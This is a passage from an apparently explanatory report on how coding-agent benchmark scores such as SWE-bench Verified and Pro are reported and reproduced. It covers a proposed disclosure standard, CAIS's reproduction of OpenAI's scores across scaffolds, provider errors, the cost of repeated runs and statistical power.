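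The exact averages deserve little weight, because one person scored every paper in a single pass. For example, the original SWE-bench paper received 0 for its scaffold because it tested models with a plain prompt and no agent, but Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that another auditor might have marked that item "not applicable". The papers introduce benchmarks rather than announce new models, so they are only indirect evidence about what laboratories publish when they launch a model.

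A short reporting standard for Verified could combine the proposals in these papers with what Epoch AI already publishes:

1. **Tasks:** the version of the benchmark, the number of tasks counted and the name of every task left out. The evaluator should also decide before the run whether a timeout counts as a failure, and report how many there were.
2. **Model:** its exact identifier, the effort setting, the company whose servers ran it and the dates of the runs. A developer can redirect a name such as "gpt-4o" to a newer model without announcing it.
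3. **Scaffold:** its name and version, the full prompt, the tools and the limits on steps, tokens and time.
4. **Attempts:** how many patches the agent wrote for each one it submitted, how it chose between them, how many runs the evaluator averaged and how much those runs differed.
5. **Environment:** the image digest, the processor and memory limits, and whether the agent could use the network or see later commits.
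6. **Grader:** its version and any changes to the tests or the parser.
7. **Results:** the outcome, patch and log for every task, and the average cost.
8. **Checks:** searches for memorised or copied fixes, and a second score without the tasks that audits have found faulty.

The last item follows Ganhotra, who argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Gorinova and colleagues would also require every submission to include one experiment that changes something other than the model, such as the scaffold. That would show how sensitive the score is to such changes.

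Epoch AI's page on Verified comes close to this standard. It describes the prompt, tools, token limits and excluded tasks, and includes a numbered log of changes that states whether each should affect scores. For example, version 2.0.2 corrected how Epoch AI counted reasoning tokens for Google's models, and Epoch AI did not expect the correction to affect existing scores.

Disclosing how each score was produced lets readers see when a comparison is unfair and lets other evaluators repeat it under equal conditions. Disclosure alone doesn't make the scores comparable, though. If one laboratory allowed 50 steps and another allowed 500, readers may still not know how the first laboratory's model would have scored with more steps.

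### Reproducing a published score first

A low score may reflect a weakness in the model or a mistake in the evaluator's set-up. Running the gold patches catches faults in the grader and the environment, but not a badly configured model. CAIS therefore tried to reproduce OpenAI's results on SWE-bench Pro before relying on its own. It ran three OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, and compared the results with the published scores. It also ran them in Terminus-2, the scaffold it had chosen for its public comparison.

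| Model | Published by OpenAI | CAIS, in Codex | CAIS, in Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |

Comparing the first two columns tests CAIS's set-up, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the scaffold. In Codex, CAIS's scores differed from OpenAI's by 0.3 to 3.7 points. If CAIS had run only Terminus-2, its score for GPT-5.4 mini would have been 16 points below the published one, and it could not have told whether the scaffold or a mistake was responsible. The Codex run suggests that the scaffold accounts for about 12 of those points.

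All three reproductions scored lower than the originals, so there may be a small systematic difference. One possible cause is that CAIS hid the repository history and blocked GitHub, where a model might otherwise have found the fix. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, removing later commits lowered GPT-5.4's score on the same benchmark by 3.3 points, but CAIS did not test this explanation. Its hardware may also have differed from OpenAI's. CAIS reports using eight processors, 16 GB of memory and 100 minutes per task.

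For Anthropic's models, CAIS compared the published scores only with its own results in Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4%, against a published 51.6%. The effects of two differences, such as a less suitable scaffold and a longer time limit, could have offset each other, so this match is weaker evidence than a match in Anthropic's own scaffold would have been.

The company that serves the model can also cause a reproduction to fail. Epoch AI tested open models through several providers on a science test and found that some cut answers short or returned errors. In one case, a provider did not receive the effort setting correctly, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI found more of these problems with newer models, which people most want to compare.

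Matching the published score shows that the new set-up resembles the developer's, but the score could still be wrong because the same weak tests or memorised fixes may affect both results. Tasks that no run solves are worth checking separately. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken rather than too hard.

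### What do repeated runs cost?

The price of an evaluation is

models × scaffolds × runs × tasks × cost per attempt.

The table shows what it would cost to compare two models with five runs each on all 500 tasks. It uses the prices from Vals AI's tests, which were 10 cents an attempt for a DeepSeek model and $1.29 for Claude Opus 5.

| Design | Attempts | At $0.10 each | At $1.29 each |
|---|---|---|---|
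| One shared scaffold | 5,000 | $500 | $6,450 |
| Each developer's own scaffold | 5,000 | $500 | $6,450 |
| Shared scaffold and developer's own | 10,000 | $1,000 | $12,900 |
| Both models in three scaffolds | 15,000 | $1,500 | $19,350 |

The true cost could be quite different, because some scaffolds use many times more tokens than others for the same task. The table also leaves out the engineers' time, which may cost more than the runs when a set-up needs repair. These sums are small for a large laboratory, which has little excuse for announcing a single run. A university group may be unable to afford a crossed design with an expensive model.

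Using fewer tasks saves money but makes the result much less precise. Liu and colleagues calculate that if two agents each attempt 100 tasks, a test that treats the samples as independent is likely to detect a difference only if it is at least roughly 17 points. A paired test can detect a smaller difference, but with 100 tasks it is still unlikely to detect one of 3 points. Anthropic recommends that teams developing an agent start with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes often have large effects.

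An evaluator with a limited budget may learn more from testing in a second scaffold than from extra runs in the first. Going from five runs to ten makes each average slightly more stable, but testing both models in another scaffold could show that their ranking reverses there, which no number of runs in the first scaffold would show. The evaluator should fix the number of runs in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until a difference becomes significant will eventually find one by chance.
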